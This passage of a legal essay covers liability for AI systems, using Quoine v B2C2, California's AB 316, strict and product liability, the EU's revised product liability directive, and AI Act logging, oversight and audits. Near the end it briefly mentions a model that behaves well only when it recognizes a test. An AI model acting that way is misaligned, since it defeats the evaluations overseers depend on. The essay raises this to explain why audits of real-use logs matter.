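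The argument about causation is weaker than the one about intent. A court can ask whether dangerous answers of a given kind were foreseeable without requiring the developer to have foreseen how the network would reach them, just as the court in *Hughes* did not require anyone to have foreseen the explosion. This reply does not work for intent, because an owner can foresee that a trading program might manipulate prices without wanting it to. The owner may have been careless, but a law against intentional manipulation does not forbid carelessness.

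Lawyers have proposed two ways around this. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent was never simply a description of a person's mental state. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, accept that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They worry that rules based on intent could shield the use of AI from liability, so they recommend objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

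Inferring intent is reasonable if the owner of the trading program saw the cancelled orders, understood them and left the program running. It is much less convincing on the program's first day, when the owner knew nothing about the tactic. An objective standard describes the owner's fault in that case more accurately, as a failure to supervise the program properly. But where a statute requires intent, legislators may have to change it before a court can apply such a standard.

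Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a system only assists a person, courts could keep using the existing tests to some extent. When it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. A developer who could not predict an output would still have to explain why nobody had limited what the system could do.

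### Quoine v B2C2

In 2017 two computer programs made a series of trades overnight, and a court later had to decide what one of the programmers had known about them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it using a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself. The program normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders. Boonen realized that it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

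On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed its own orders. That program provided about 98 per cent of the market's supply of orders, and over the next six days the supply almost ran out. Quoine's system then flagged two customers who might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate.

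Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the buyers had made a mistake, so the contracts were not binding. This defence can succeed only if the other side knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But nobody at either company knew about the trades until after they happened.

The trial judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared B2C2's trading program to a kitchen blender. Neither machine knows what it is doing, so a court that needs to establish knowledge has to look at the person who made the machine work as it did, who is the cook for a blender and the programmer for a trading program. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges agreed. They considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. If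 only knowledge at the time of writing counted, a programmer could later notice that other people were making a mistake and let the program go on exploiting it.

Some commentators had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that somebody else will make in the future. The majority replied that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and need not have known the details. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and that he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The evidence did not support this. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

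Lord Mance, who dissented, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew about the trades would have thought of them. Boonen's own reaction, the morning after the trades, was to send Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Lord Mance thought the law should let Quoine reverse trades that both sides immediately recognized as the result of an error, as long as no third party would suffer.

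The majority's best argument is that both sides chose to let programs trade for them without reserving a right to review the results. Traders need to know that a completed trade will stand. But a price 250 times the market rate is rare and easy to recognize, so Lord Mance's exception would probably have created little uncertainty.

Neither court decided what should happen when a program has learned how to trade. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be "said to have a mind of its own". In December 2020, SCL's *Explainable machine learning* noted that the question had not yet reached the British courts, although the UK Supreme Court had said it was confident that judges could identify the governing mind behind a robot, as they do for a company.

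The Court of Appeal's definition of a deterministic program makes this question harder. The judges defined it as a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and then took this to mean that the program does just what its programmer told it to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* similarly describes deterministic programs as ones that apply pre-programmed rules. But the AND perceptron always gives the same output for the same input, even though no programmer chose its parameters.

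Suppose B2C2 had trained a neural network on simulated markets, and the network had learned to quote a price of 10 bitcoin whenever there were no other orders. With fixed parameters and no random numbers, it would have been as deterministic as Boonen's program. But Boonen would not have chosen the price, so asking him why he chose it would have been pointless. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would probably have kept the money unless Boonen had rewarded the network for exploiting mistakes or had noticed it doing so. Lord Mance's test would give the same result for both programs, because it does not depend on what anyone foresaw.

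### Blaming the machine

Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, distinguishes harms that come from human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harms that come from an AI's own judgement, which people influenced but did not design. The distinction may help lawyers decide which rule to apply, but it could also tempt a defendant to claim that the machine acted alone. The two are hard to separate in a trained model, because every output depends on data and an objective that developers chose.

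Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

The company behind the bedtime stories could therefore not defend itself in California by arguing that its model wrote the story on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the rhythm would make a child sleepwalk, which would probably defeat a negligence claim. AB 316 stops defendants from using the computer as a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum feared they would, but it does not make developers liable for every output they did not foresee.

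### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. In many countries this applies to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. A demolition company cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted where a particular brick would land. One reason for making it pay is that some risk remains after every precaution.

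Bathaee thinks strict liability is a poor solution for AI. It is supposed to encourage people to take precautions or decide how much financial risk to accept, and he argues they can do neither if they cannot foresee what a system will do. But deciding how much risk to accept requires only a statistical prediction. Suppose people use a program 10 million times a year, and tests suggest that one use in a million causes an injury costing $50,000. The company can expect about ten injuries a year, costing $500,000, or 5 cents per use. It can add this to the price, buy insurance, or decide not to sell the program. Even if the true rate is ten times higher, the cost is only 50 cents per use.

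Bathaee's objection is stronger for harms that nobody has thought to test for, because the company then has no rate of harm from which to calculate a price. Strict liability would still compensate the victim, but the company would not know which precaution to take. Liability might encourage the company to release the program gradually and watch for unexpected injuries, so that it discovers them before many people are harmed.

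### Defective products

Product liability is often called strict because the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, which can raise questions about reasonable care again.

American courts distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A car that leaves the factory with a loose bolt has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. A wrong answer from a language model does not fit this description well, since every copy of the model has the same parameters. The injured person would usually have to argue that the design was defective. In many states this means showing that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model with a better filter, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under that test, the developer is in a similar position to a defendant in a negligence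 case.

European courts ask whether a product was as safe as people have a right to expect. Lerch (2023) argues in *All Agents Created Equal?* that this test could lead to different standards for different kinds of software. If engineers write the traffic rules into a self-driving car explicitly, people can expect the car to follow them correctly. If the car has learned to drive from examples, its behaviour only approximates the rules, and the law may tolerate some errors. A manufacturer could then face a lower standard because it chose a method whose results are harder to guarantee.

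Passengers and pedestrians would have good reason to object to this, because they care whether the car stops at a red light, regardless of how its makers built it. Lerch asks whether the law might require explicit rules where a system has to guarantee certain behaviour. A manufacturer could also combine the two methods, as in the earlier example of a delivery vehicle, where a network chooses the speed and a simple controller limits it.

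### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the original text covered products marketed after 9 December, and a correction made the start a day earlier. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

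Software, including AI, now clearly counts as a product under the EU's product liability directive, which covers injuries, including psychological harm, and damage to property. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive concerns damage to natural persons, so a company that loses money because of a faulty trading program cannot claim compensation under it.

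When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. This factor was already in the original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces. The maker of Matthias's robot dog therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that the dog did not gallop when it left the factory. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harmful behaviour. This rejects the idea that a machine's unpredictability excuses its maker. But the child's family would still have to show that the dog was less safe than people have a right to expect.

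Opacity could make this very hard to prove, so the directive requires courts to presume part of the case in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to hand over relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
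| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for trained models. A company might hand over all 675 billion parameters of a model without helping the injured person prove anything. If she can show that a defect probably caused her injury, the court can presume that it did, and the company has to prove otherwise. Bathaee feared that opacity would stop victims from proving their cases, but under this rule it can count against the company. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a patient took a different dose from the one its program recommended.

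### The undiscoverable-defect defence

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere at the time. The company's own ignorance is therefore not a defence. Neither is too little testing, because a defect that more tests would have revealed was discoverable.

The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have predicted the output. Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 1995, under the old rules, after a bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. The manufacturer said it could not have detected the tiny crack in that bottle, but the court rejected the defence because manufacturers already knew that bottles could have such cracks. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model sometimes recommends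 dangerous doses cannot use the defence merely because it did not know which patient would receive one.

The bedtime-story company has a better case. A court might find the program defective because people have a right to expect that a bedtime story will not injure a child. But no doctor or scientist had ever recorded the effect of the rhythm, so the company could probably prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the girl fell. This defence would not cover the boy's fall in June, because the company had known about the danger since March. If the program runs on the company's own servers, the company still controls it and cannot argue that only its knowledge on the day of release matters.

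Member states can withhold this defence in some circumstances, so the girl's family might receive compensation in one country and nothing in another. Apart from such exceptions, national rules are supposed to match the directive closely.

### National laws and the withdrawn proposal

A directive generally has to become part of national law before an injured person can rely on it against a company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* recorded that the German government adopted a draft bill in December 2025 and that the French government had not answered a parliamentary question about when it would present one. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* still described uneven progress. If a country misses the deadline, people there may have to use the old rules for a while, even for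 new products.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, so the injured person would not have had to trace the connection through a neural network. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A person who loses a job opportunity because of a biased hiring program, for example, has to rely on other laws, because the product directive does not cover that loss.

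### Records and audits

Lawsuits come after harm and depend on evidence that somebody kept. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety rules for AI systems, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. It also requires companies to design these systems so people can oversee them, disregard their outputs, and stop them. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as elevators.

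A developer who cannot predict an output can still record it. A log of the input, the output and the model version lets investigators establish what happened, even if they cannot explain why. They may still be unable to reproduce the output, because other customers' requests can change a model's answer, as the Thinking Machines Lab experiment showed. A company can also lose a lawsuit because it failed to provide a log. According to the product directive's preamble, the absence of a legally required log is a reason to presume that a product was defective.

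Human oversight does not require prediction either, but the overseer has to recognize a bad output before it does harm. A fast system can do harm before anyone reacts, as Wiener warned, so a company cannot make it safe just by assigning somebody to watch it. The overseer may also come to trust a system too much because it is nearly always right, so the AI Act requires companies to make overseers aware of this tendency.

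Bengio and colleagues report that most measures for managing AI risks are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. Audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, are one way to check whether companies do what they claim. Suppose a company reports that one answer in 10,000 is harmful. An auditor draws 30,000 answers at random from its logs, expecting about three harmful ones, and finds twelve. If the company's figure were correct, fewer than one such audit in 10,000 would find at least twelve, so the figure is almost certainly wrong.

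Unlike testing before release, an audit like this draws on logs of actual use, so a model cannot pass by behaving well only when it recognizes a test. But the auditor has to know what a harmful answer looks like. Before the girl's accident, an auditor who read the story in the company's logs would have counted it as harmless.
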